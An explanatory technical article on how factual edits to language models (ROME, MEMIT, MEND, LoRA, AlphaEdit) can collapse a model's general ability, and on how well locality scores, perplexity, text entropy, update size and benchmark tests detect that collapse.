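# Collapse of edited language models: how factual edits can break a model, and how to detect and prevent it

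## How a factual edit works and what collapse means

Model editing techniques change what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact. An editor alters a small part of the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, without retraining the model. Usually the rest of the model's behaviour stays much the same, but sometimes one edit ruins the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an editing method called ROME to insert the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Afterwards GPT-J produced incoherent text and scored close to random guessing on three standard tests. The fact was true and too recent for GPT-J to contain, so this was the kind of update people want editing for.

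GPT-J is now an old model. Later in the same year, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* that two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in normal use withstand single ROME edits whose subject is the first word of the prompt, such as "Twitter". In the earlier study, however, a long enough series of difficult edits did break Mistral-7B.

People edit a model's weights because facts go out of date and retraining a large model for each change costs too much. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that names Theresa May, not Boris Johnson, as the British prime minister. A developer could continue training the model on the one corrected answer (fine-tuning), but this tends to overfit, so the model gives the new answer where it does not belong or only for the exact wording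 of the training example. After a good edit, the model should give the new answer to the original question and to rewordings such as "Who is the UK PM?", and its answers to unrelated questions such as "What sports team does Messi play for?" should stay the same.

The edited model should also still be able to do everything else it could do before. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe this as an implicit assumption of editing research, and say that, as far as they knew, no earlier work had tested it directly.

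### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token separately. The outputs of both modules are added to the vector. The feed-forward module multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$.

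Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that this module works like a memory. On their account, each hidden unit has a key, which responds to some pattern in the input text, and a value, which represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The module's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this as one interpretation of the module.

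ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) relies on a coarser version. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). In ROME, the key $k$ is the entire vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject, and the value $v = Wk$ is the vector that comes out. In this example, the key represents the Space Needle, and the value encodes properties of it, including its city.

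They looked at that token and that module because of an experiment they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored the internal values from the noise-free run, one location at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This is decent evidence that middle feed-forward layers matter for recall, but weaker evidence that a fact is stored in any one of them. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that a new fact could be stored equally well in any middle layer.

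### What ROME computes

ROME first computes a key vector for the subject. It places several short random texts in front of the subject, records the key each time, and takes the average, known as the prefixed key. It uses an average because the same subject produces somewhat different keys in different contexts.

It then finds a new value $v_*$ by gradient descent, adjusting this vector with all the weights frozen until the model completes the prompt with the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Twitter is a" close to what they were, so that the model does not start describing Twitter as a different kind of thing.

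The last step changes $W$ to a new matrix $\hat W$ by solving

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k = v_* .$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ are their values. The edit must map the subject's key exactly to the new value while keeping the total squared error on the other keys as small as possible.

Suppose, as Meng and colleagues do, that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum for $K$ and $V$. Write the edited matrix as $\hat W = W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the update matrix. A little algebra then shows that the edit raises the squared error on the old associations by exactly

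$$\|\Delta K\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^{\top}), \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

The old keys affect the problem only through their second-moment matrix $C$, which records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Changing $W$ along a heavily used direction alters the outputs for old keys more than an equal change along a direction they hardly use. The best $\Delta$ has rank one, and its effect on any other key $x$ is proportional to $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}x$, the dot product of $x$ with a version of the subject's key $k$ in which the heavily used directions are scaled down.

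Nobody has a list of the keys from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 key vectors collected at every kind of token in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. $C$ gives little protection to types of key that are rare in that sample, because they add almost nothing to the quantity being minimised. The minimisation has an exact solution, but the released code mixed two versions of the subject's key when computing it. Yang and colleagues later traced ROME's single-edit collapses to that mismatch.

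### MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning, MEND and LoRA

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the exact constraint and minimised a single sum of squared errors over old and new associations together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and $R$ holds the gaps between the wanted values and the current ones, the update for one layer is

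$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the estimated second moment of ordinary keys times a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old associations count against the new. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It edits them in ascending order, lets each one close an equal share of the gap, and recomputes the keys before moving on, because a change in one layer alters what every later layer receives. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as its representative of the "locate-then-edit" methods, the group to which ROME also belongs.

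Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact by ordinary gradient descent, usually in one layer, and after each step pushes every weight back to within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. It does not use keys or $C$. In the ROME experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.0005 for GPT-2-XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J. The limit bounds how far each weight can move, but does not distinguish directions that ordinary text uses from those it does not.

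MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, trains small helper networks before any edits are made. It uses the fact that the fine-tuning gradient of a weight matrix, for one token of one example, is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $u$ and an error signal $\delta$ at its output. A helper network receives $u$ and $\delta$ and returns modified versions, whose product becomes the update. The helper can be small because it handles $2d$ numbers for a $d \times d$ matrix instead of $d^2$. Its training rewards the new answer on related prompts and penalises any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated prompt. The weakness is that the helper learns to edit the original model. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND deteriorates as the edited weights move away from the pretrained ones and eventually loses its ability to edit. Work on helper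 networks continues, for example in *HiEdit* (2026), a method for long series of edits.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a general fine-tuning technique also used for edits. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to $W$. The resulting change has low rank, like ROME's, but standard LoRA finds it by gradient descent on the training examples and has nothing like $C$ to limit the effect on the keys of ordinary text.

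### How researchers score an edit

Most test edits come from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to edit into the model, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in a city other than Paris. The facts are deliberately false because an edit towards an answer that the model already rates as likely is too easy a test. Each record also has the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of it, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as the Louvre. The model should still give the original answer to these neighbourhood prompts after the edit.

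ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older dataset that Levy and colleagues made for question answering in 2017 and editing researchers later adapted. Each record has a question, a rephrasing of it, and an unrelated question drawn at random. Gupta and colleagues show the difference in format with the ZsRE prompt "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" and the CounterFact prompt "Porto is a twin city of".

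Three scores are standard:

- Edit success (also "efficacy" or "reliability") is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalisation is the same measure on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Locality (also "specificity") is the share of unrelated or neighbouring prompts on which the answer survives.

Edit success means different things on ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, while CounterFact only requires it to be more probable than the old answer. An edit can therefore succeed on CounterFact even if the model would give a third answer.

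Edits that generalise better tend to be less local. On CounterFact with GPT-2-XL, Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning carried the new answer over to 87.9% of paraphrases but left only 40.4% of neighbourhood prompts intact. Constrained fine-tuning left 70.3% of neighbourhood prompts intact but reached only 48.7% of paraphrases. ROME scored 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbourhood prompts, compared with the unedited model's neighbourhood score of 78.1%. On GPT-J, the model that the Twitter edit later broke, ROME's edit success was 99.9% and its neighbourhood score was 78.9%, down from 83.0% before editing. These scores can be high even if some edits cause collapse, because they are averages over thousands of edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model, and a handful of ruined copies barely changes them. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed collapse because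 it averaged results or tested only a sample of the edits.

Meng and colleagues point out that ZsRE's locality score hardly changes when an edit damages the model, because the edit is unlikely to disturb a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Every method they tried on GPT-2-XL scored between 23% and 25%, as did the unedited model. Gupta and colleagues found another problem with ZsRE: about 70% of the time, facts inserted as ZsRE questions did not turn up in ordinary prose. After one successful edit, GPT-2-XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's year of birth when asked, but still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

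### What counts as collapse

Collapse is the loss of a model's general ability after editing, where general ability means performance on tasks unrelated to the edited fact. A collapsed model produces degenerate text or scores near chance on ordinary tests. After the worst single ROME edit that Yang and colleagues found for GPT-J, the model's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 51.9% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%. It fell from 49.5% to 26.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings to a passage and guessing scores 25%. On LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage, it fell from 61.4% to zero, the same as guessing.

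A failed edit is different from collapse, because the model does not adopt the new fact but may otherwise work normally. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 107 difficult edits in a row to GPT-2-XL, only 23 succeeded, yet the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Conversely, Gupta and colleagues observe that the ROME edits that crippled their models had succeeded, in that the model preferred the new answer. Edit success alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model has collapsed.

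An edit that also changes related facts has poor locality, but the model has not collapsed if it otherwise works. After Meng and colleagues used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2-XL, the model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine, but it still produced fluent English.

Gradual degradation is harder to separate from collapse because it affects the same abilities. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME one fact at a time and tracked its scores on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Scores fell slowly as edits accumulated, then dropped suddenly after a single edit. They call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting, and the edit that triggers the drop a disabling edit. Strictly, a disabling edit causes collapse by itself, and with ROME, the same edit broke the model even when applied alone to an unedited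 copy. Models edited with MEMIT also broke eventually, after roughly 1,400 edits in GPT-J, but the edit at which they broke did not cause collapse when made first.

Yang and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean damage from directly editing one model's weights. In machine learning, the phrase also refers to the decline of successive models trained on text generated by earlier ones, which has little in common with damage from editing.

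Researchers have two main ways to tell whether an edited model has collapsed. One is to run ordinary tests and see whether the scores are near chance. The other is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token on a sample of text. Perplexity rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text, and measuring it takes far less compute than running the tests. Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeded 1,000. In extreme cases both methods give the same result. The GPT-J model with the near-chance scores above had a perplexity of about 184,000, up from 50.

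In between, the two criteria can disagree. Yang and colleagues also applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama-2-7B with MEMIT:

| Measure on Llama-2-7B | Chance | Before editing | After 107 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 37.3 | 99.8 |
| PIQA (%) | 50 | 78.5 | 70.7 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 25 | 57.1 | 47.5 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 0 | 68.1 | 49.2 |
| MMLU, four subjects (%) | 25 | 36.9 | 28.3 |
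| Natural Questions (%) | 0 | 18.6 | 1.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 0 | 20.4 | 6.9 |

A perplexity of 99.8 is far below 1,000, so by that criterion the model did not collapse. Its scores on PIQA and HellaSwag also show only moderate degradation, but it is close to guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and Natural Questions, which requires exact factual answers. Part of the difference is that Llama-2-7B was already weak on those two tests before editing, so its scores had less room to fall. But it lost more than nine tenths of its original score on Natural Questions, which a low starting point doesn't easily explain. A reported collapse rate therefore depends on which sign of collapse the researchers measured, the threshold they used, and how well the unedited model did on the tests they picked.

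## Telling a broken model from a working one

Of the three standard scores, locality comes closest to a test for collapse, because it measures whether the edit changed answers it should have left alone. It can still be badly wrong. In a 2024 study of collapse, Yang and colleagues compared two edits to GPT-2-XL. One changed the maker of Apple's Motion to Microsoft, and the other changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto.

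| Measure on GPT-2-XL | Unedited | After the Motion edit | After the Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | – | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to reference texts | – | 69.08 | 43.65 |
| N-gram entropy | – | 612.29 | 642.65 |
| Perplexity | 68.39 | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA (%, chance is 50) | 70.84 | 54.62 | 70.78 |

After the Motion edit, the model scored close to chance on PIQA, while the Vanderbilt edit left its perplexity and PIQA score almost unchanged. Yet judged by locality alone, the Motion edit was perfect and the Vanderbilt edit was a failure. The second and third rows show two metrics from the ROME paper for scoring generated text. One compares the model's text with reference texts, and the other measures how varied its word pairs and triples are. The broken model scores higher than the working one on the first metric, and their scores on the second differ by only 5%.

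### Why locality misses collapse

Yang and colleagues blame the small number of prompts and the simplicity of the task. The locality score for one edit comes from a handful of prompts, so it depends heavily on luck. Harder questions do not help much if there are still only a few of them. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) gives an example in which each edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested for locality on a few MMLU questions. ROME scored lowest of all the methods, but only 1.17% below the unedited model. The paper warns that results from so few questions can be random.

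Averaging over many edits evens out chance variation but hides rare failures. ROME broke GPT-J on 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 edits, so even if the locality score fell to zero for all 85, the average would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The locality test is also too easy. The answer to a locality prompt is only a word or two, and on CounterFact the model only has to give the original answer a higher probability than the new one. A model that ranked the two at random would be right half the time, and broken models seem to do roughly that. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B in rounds of 100. On CounterFact the model ended with an edit success of 62.3% and a neighbourhood score of 48.1%, which could be mistaken for the results of a mediocre editing method.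 On ZsRE, where the model must predict the answer, the same two scores were 0.08% and 1.4%. Its GLUE scores were already near zero after 3,000 edits.

Even when a model hasn't collapsed, locality scores hardly reflect how much it has changed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. They repeated this while lowering the weight MEMIT gives to old associations from 1.5 million to 150, which lets the edit disturb other keys more. The neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of test prompts on which the model kept its original most likely next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

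On ZsRE, the locality score is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly. It rose from 38.5% before editing to 42.9% after the least restrained edit, even though that edit left the model's most likely next token unchanged on only 29.4% of the questions.

Part of the explanation is that the unedited model's answer often differs from the dataset's. Liu and colleagues took 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and had another language model judge the unedited Llama-3's answers, which agreed with the dataset on only about a third of them. The scoring also gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer when it predicts the later ones, so after "Massachusetts" it can add "Institute of Technology" without using the question. Llama-3 predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on questions where its answer agreed with the dataset's and 37.6% where it did not. This three-point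 gap suggests that erasing the facts from the model would lower its score only slightly.

Their alternative is to compare the edited model with the unedited one directly. For a prompt $q$, let $p$ and $p'$ be the two models' probability distributions over the next token. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

which is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as the distributions separate. The other is the share of the original model's $k$ most likely next tokens that are still among the top $k$ after the edit. Both are cheap, needing one pass through each model per prompt and no answer key. But they cover only the first token after the prompt, so a model that begins its answer normally and then degenerates would pass. They also measure change, which isn't always harm.

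### When a high score means that nothing happened

Zhang and colleagues argue that high neighbourhood scores, which measure locality, "can arise trivially when edits fail to modify the model". They were defending their own method, REVIVE, a filter that keeps edits away from a weight matrix's dominant singular directions. Adding REVIVE to NSE, an editor for long series of edits, lowered the neighbourhood score on Llama-3-8B from 86.1% to 65.7%.

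A model can have a high neighbourhood score because editing barely changed it, and the paper's own results support this. The unedited Llama-3-8B had the highest neighbourhood score, 89.7%, with an edit success of 7.0%. This explanation is less convincing for NSE. Without the filter, NSE succeeded on 77.6% of its edits to Llama-3-8B and 89.0% of those to GPT-J, so it clearly modified both models. On GPT-J, the filter raised edit success by only six points and lowered the neighbourhood score by eleven. Some of that loss is probably a real side effect of editing more forcefully.

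### Teacher forcing and answers cut short

In teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens instead of its own. Models are normally trained this way, but a user has no correct answer to supply. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other evaluation shortcuts inflate edit success. They built a dataset of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections and edited each model to correct its wrong answers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success when the edited model had to answer as it would for a user, compared with about 96% under standard scoring.

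To find the source of the gap, the researchers took 3,000 of the questions and changed how edits to Llama-3-8B were scored, one step at a time. The fine-tuning method they tested trains on every token of the new answer, and they used a repaired version of ROME.

| Scoring of edit success on Llama-3-8B (%) | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
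| Model continues from its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Output no longer cut at the correct answer's length | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to answer placed before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The paper attributes most of the problem to teacher forcing and to cutting the output to the length of the correct answer. In this sequence, cutting the output has a far larger effect than teacher forcing. Teacher forcing has a larger effect when the prompt includes the instruction. In that setting, removing teacher forcing lowered MEMIT's score from 90.7% to 78.6%.

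Truncating the output before scoring also hides repetition, the clearest sign of collapse. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. A scorer that checks only the first three words marks this as a success. However, a model that keeps generating text after its answer has not necessarily collapsed. A plain instruction to answer the question brought the fine-tuned model's score back up from 20.2% to 52.8%, so some of these models could still stop in time when the prompt made clear what kind of answer was needed.

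In the same study, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another. Averaged over three models, every method except fine-tuning was close to useless, with a realistic edit success of 9.3%, compared with 40.5% for fine-tuning. The standard scores often fell too. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT scored zero for edit success and locality under either kind of scoring, and ROME scored only 3.4% and 2.0% even with teacher forcing. Very low standard scores are therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong.

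High scores on standard editing tests are weak evidence that a model still works. After 1,000 ZsRE edits by fine-tuning, Mistral-7B scored 92.5% on edit success and 81.3% on locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same. When the model had to generate its own answers to the locality questions, its score was 18.7%. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate lookup table, had perfect locality on the study's own questions, but its edit success was about 2% under realistic testing.

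### Perplexity

Perplexity avoids these problems by testing the model on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the edit. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 for GPT-J. After the worst ROME edit, GPT-J's perplexity reached 184,000. This is worse than guessing uniformly, so the model was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

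Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so Yang and colleagues built a fixed set of texts, ME-PPL, for their 2024 study. It contains 10,000 English sentences with an average length of 22.6 words, drawn from seven collections in roughly the proportions common in pretraining. Half come from OpenWebText and a quarter from C4, both collections of web pages. There are also subsets of 1,000 and 50 sentences. They report that the size of the set made almost no difference to how well perplexity tracked task scores, so they used the 50 sentences to scan for single edits that cause collapse. Even so, the full scan of four methods, three models and two datasets took about 43 days on one A100 graphics processor, and running six benchmarks after every edit would have been impractical.

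To check perplexity against task scores, one study edited GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B to produce 23 levels of damage in each. Twenty levels were spread between the unedited model's perplexity and 1,000, and three more were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. Any editing method could be used to reach them. A single ROME edit raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 9,613, and 18 edits by constrained fine-tuning raised it to 97. The study then ran PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA on all of these models, and three further tests on the Llama-2 ones. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task, and all rank correlations were significant at the 1% level. The correlations were weaker on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where scores reached their minimum early.

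This is good evidence that perplexity usually rises as an edited model gets worse, but weaker evidence for the threshold of 1,000. A rank correlation shows only that the two measures tend to put models in the same order, not what score to expect at a given perplexity. The experiment also took 1,000 as the boundary from the start, with the three highest levels representing collapsed models. Yang and colleagues intend perplexity to flag drastic changes in an edited model and do not recommend it for precise comparisons between different models.

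Above the threshold, the exact perplexity means little. After 107 difficult edits in a row, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 2,120 with constrained fine-tuning and 119 billion with ROME, but its PIQA scores were 58.9% and 54.0%, both near chance. Below the threshold, a model can still be seriously damaged, like the Llama-2-7B that was near chance on MMLU at a perplexity of 99.8. The threshold is also specific to this text. The unedited models already have perplexities of 37 to 68, probably because the short sentences give them little context. And because the sentences are all English prose, a model that had lost only its ability to write code or French might stay below the threshold.

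### Entropy of generated text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. The text it writes itself can also show collapse. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, had each edited model write ten samples and measured the entropy of the words in them,

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of the text made up of the word $w$. They then adjusted for the size of the vocabulary. A typical model broken by ROME repeats a single word without end. That word's share is then close to 1 and every other word's is close to 0, so the entropy is close to zero. A model that used $n$ words equally often would score $\log n$.

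The weakness of this test is that entropy rises with variety whether or not the text makes sense. Words picked at random from the dictionary would score higher than good prose. The n-gram entropy in the ROME paper has the same problem, even though it counts word pairs and triples instead of single words, because unrelated words rarely repeat a pair. A collapsed model can therefore pass the test. The Motion edit scored 612, against 643 for the harmless Vanderbilt edit. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-J scored 622 before editing and 594 after 10,000 MEMIT edits, a fall of less than 5%, but other measures showed that the edited model was badly broken. The similarity of its writing to the reference texts had dropped from 29.6 to 5.2, and its edit success and neighbourhood score on CounterFact were both about 54%, close to chance.

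Low entropy in generated text is a useful sign that a model is broken, but normal entropy is weak evidence that it works. The test takes more computation than measuring perplexity on a few sentences, because the model has to generate its samples one token at a time. However, the researcher can also read the samples, and a glance at ten of them would reveal word salad that has normal entropy.

### The size of the update

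The size of the weight change can warn of a broken model before anyone runs it. In their study of editing at scale, Gupta and colleagues measured the distance between the edited layer's weights and the original ones, divided by the number of neurons in the layer. With ROME, disabling edits moved the weights by $3.339 \times 10^{-4}$ on average, and normal edits by $8.156 \times 10^{-7}$. They call this a difference of three orders of magnitude, though the ratio is about 400. The oversized updates come from the mismatch in ROME's code.

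*Rebuilding ROME* plotted thousands of single edits to GPT-J by update size and entropy and found two separate clusters. When Gupta and colleagues then edited the model sequentially, it collapsed each time at a fact from the large-update cluster. Yang and colleagues saw the same contrast in Llama-2-7B between the most damaging edit and a randomly chosen harmless one.

The check takes almost no extra computation, because the editor has already computed the update matrix $\Delta$. There is no standard threshold, though. *Rebuilding ROME* divides the norm by the number of elements in the matrix, while the earlier study divides it by the number of neurons, so their figures are not comparable. To recognize an abnormal norm, anyone using the check needs a sample of normal edits made with the same method on the same model.

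Checking a model after a long series of edits also requires a second measurement, the total distance from the original weights. Gupta and colleagues found that in GPT-J edited with MEMIT, where no single edit caused the collapse, this distance grew slowly and then jumped as the model broke. In a longer MEMIT run, Zhang and colleagues found that the norm of one GPT-J weight matrix rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and 20,947 after 10,000.

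The direction of a change matters as well as its size. When Zhang and colleagues added random changes of identical size to Llama-3-8B, those acting on the dominant singular directions sharply reduced its GLUE scores, while those acting on the weakest directions had little or no effect. A size check could therefore miss a modest update in a harmful direction or flag a large one that is harmless.

### Direct tests of general ability

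The surest way to find out whether an edited model still works is to test it on tasks. Gupta and colleagues ran their GLUE tests about every ten edits. To limit computation, they used 200 examples for each of the yes-or-no tasks, half with each answer. With that many examples, the standard error is about three percentage points when accuracy is near 70%, so the tests can detect a collapse but not a small decline.

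The choice of tasks also matters. GPT-2-XL edited with MEMIT lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before the whole model broke. A researcher would have needed to test paraphrase recognition to notice that loss, and other tasks to see that the model had not yet collapsed.

Direct tests can also be used to check the measures that take less compute. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, a single-author preprint (Anand, September 2026), reports perplexity and MMLU side by side for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model than those in the ME-PPL study. Anand edited it with 1,000 CounterFact facts using MEMIT, LoRA at a mild and an aggressive setting, and AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT that is designed to confine its updates to directions ordinary text hardly uses. The table also includes a run of MEMIT with shuffled targets, in which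 each edit inserted the answer belonging to another fact. "Order" is the sequence in which the same 1,000 edits were applied.

| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | Perplexity | Ratio to unedited | MMLU (%, chance is 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.80 | 1.0 | 62.75 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 1.2 | 60.50 |
| MEMIT, shuffled targets | 14.65 | 1.5 | 28.25 |
| AlphaEdit, third order | 15.31 | 1.6 | 51.75 |
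| Mild LoRA | 28.96 | 3.0 | 62.75 |
| AlphaEdit, first order | 30.70 | 3.1 | 27.50 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 39.23 | 4.0 | 61.00 |
| AlphaEdit, second order | 1,766.24 | 180 | 24.50 |

No perplexity cutoff separates the broken models from the working ones here. The mild LoRA and the first AlphaEdit run have nearly the same perplexity, about three times that of the unedited model, but the LoRA has kept its MMLU score and the AlphaEdit run is at chance. A threshold of 1,000 passes both, and a ratio to the unedited model can't separate them either. A cutoff low enough to flag the first AlphaEdit run would also flag the aggressive LoRA, which still scores 61%, and would miss the shuffled MEMIT run, which is close to chance at a perplexity of under 15.

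The ME-PPL experiment did not show this, perhaps because it did not include LoRA. Fine-tuning on a thousand short factual statements might make a model assign more probability to similar statements and less to ordinary prose, without erasing its knowledge. If this guess is right, perplexity is more useful for tracking one editor on one model than for comparing editors.

The MMLU scores have limits too. Anand does not give the number of questions, but every score is a whole multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which fits a sample of 400. At 62.75%, the standard error is then

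$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6275 \times 0.3725}{400}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 points. The mild LoRA's "unchanged" score means that the model got 251 questions right both before and after editing. A real decline of a few points could easily be hiding behind that, and so could a real improvement. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, which would bring the standard error down to 0.4 points. AlphaEdit's drop from 251 correct answers to 110 is far too large to be chance.

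### Edit success of 1.00 in a collapsed model

Anand reports that three of five pairings of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B-Instruct (24.25%) and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. In the *Mirage* study, by contrast, MEMIT's standard scores collapsed along with the model. The results may differ because Anand applied MEMIT edits in batches of 100, while the *Mirage* study applied edits one at a time. CounterFact's easier definition of success may also explain the difference.

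The evidence for the three collapses is weaker than the count of three in five suggests. AlphaEdit on Qwen reached chance in two of the three orders and scored 51.75% in the other. Its score also seems to depend on batch size, because runs that appear to use batches of 200 and 50 edits ended at 57.5% and 22.75%, respectively.

To save computation, Anand also estimated the second moment of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both rely on that estimate to avoid disturbing old associations, so a noisier one could make them more destructive. Anand points out that the comparison between the two methods is fair because both used the same statistics, but it remains unclear whether either would have collapsed with the full sample. LoRA does not use the estimate, so the smaller sample cannot explain its collapse on Mistral.

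### Damage that MMLU does not measure

Many deployed systems search for documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. When a document contradicts what the model remembers, the model's answer depends on which of the two carries more weight. Anand tested whether editing changes this for facts that nobody edited. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the measure is

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c),$$

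where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing one. A large positive value means that the model strongly favours the competing answer, and a large negative value that it sticks to its memory. Each question came with four kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's memory, one that reported a genuine update, one that stated a falsehood plainly, and one that backed the falsehood with an unsupported claim to authority. The main test used 174 questions on Qwen, all of which the unedited model answered correctly and with confidence.

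After the mild LoRA's 1,000 edits, the spread of these preferences on plainly false passages shrank by 36%, meaning the model responded more similarly to different facts. That might be harmless if its strongest preferences were still its most reliable, so Anand ranked the cases by strength of preference and calculated the error rate for each share of cases that a cautious system might answer. The area under this curve, which rises when strong preferences become less reliable, rose by 0.107. Among the quarter of cases with the strongest preferences, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

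To test whether any change to the weights would do this, Anand added random noise of the same size as a real editor's updates to the same layers. The noise left MMLU at 62.5% and perplexity at 9.90, and raised the area by only 0.005. Stronger noise cut MMLU to 37.25% and raised the area by 0.088, still less than the 0.102 rise from MEMIT, which left MMLU at 60.5%. General damage therefore does not seem to explain the rise. The problem would not have been visible in perplexity either, which was only 11.49 after MEMIT's edits.

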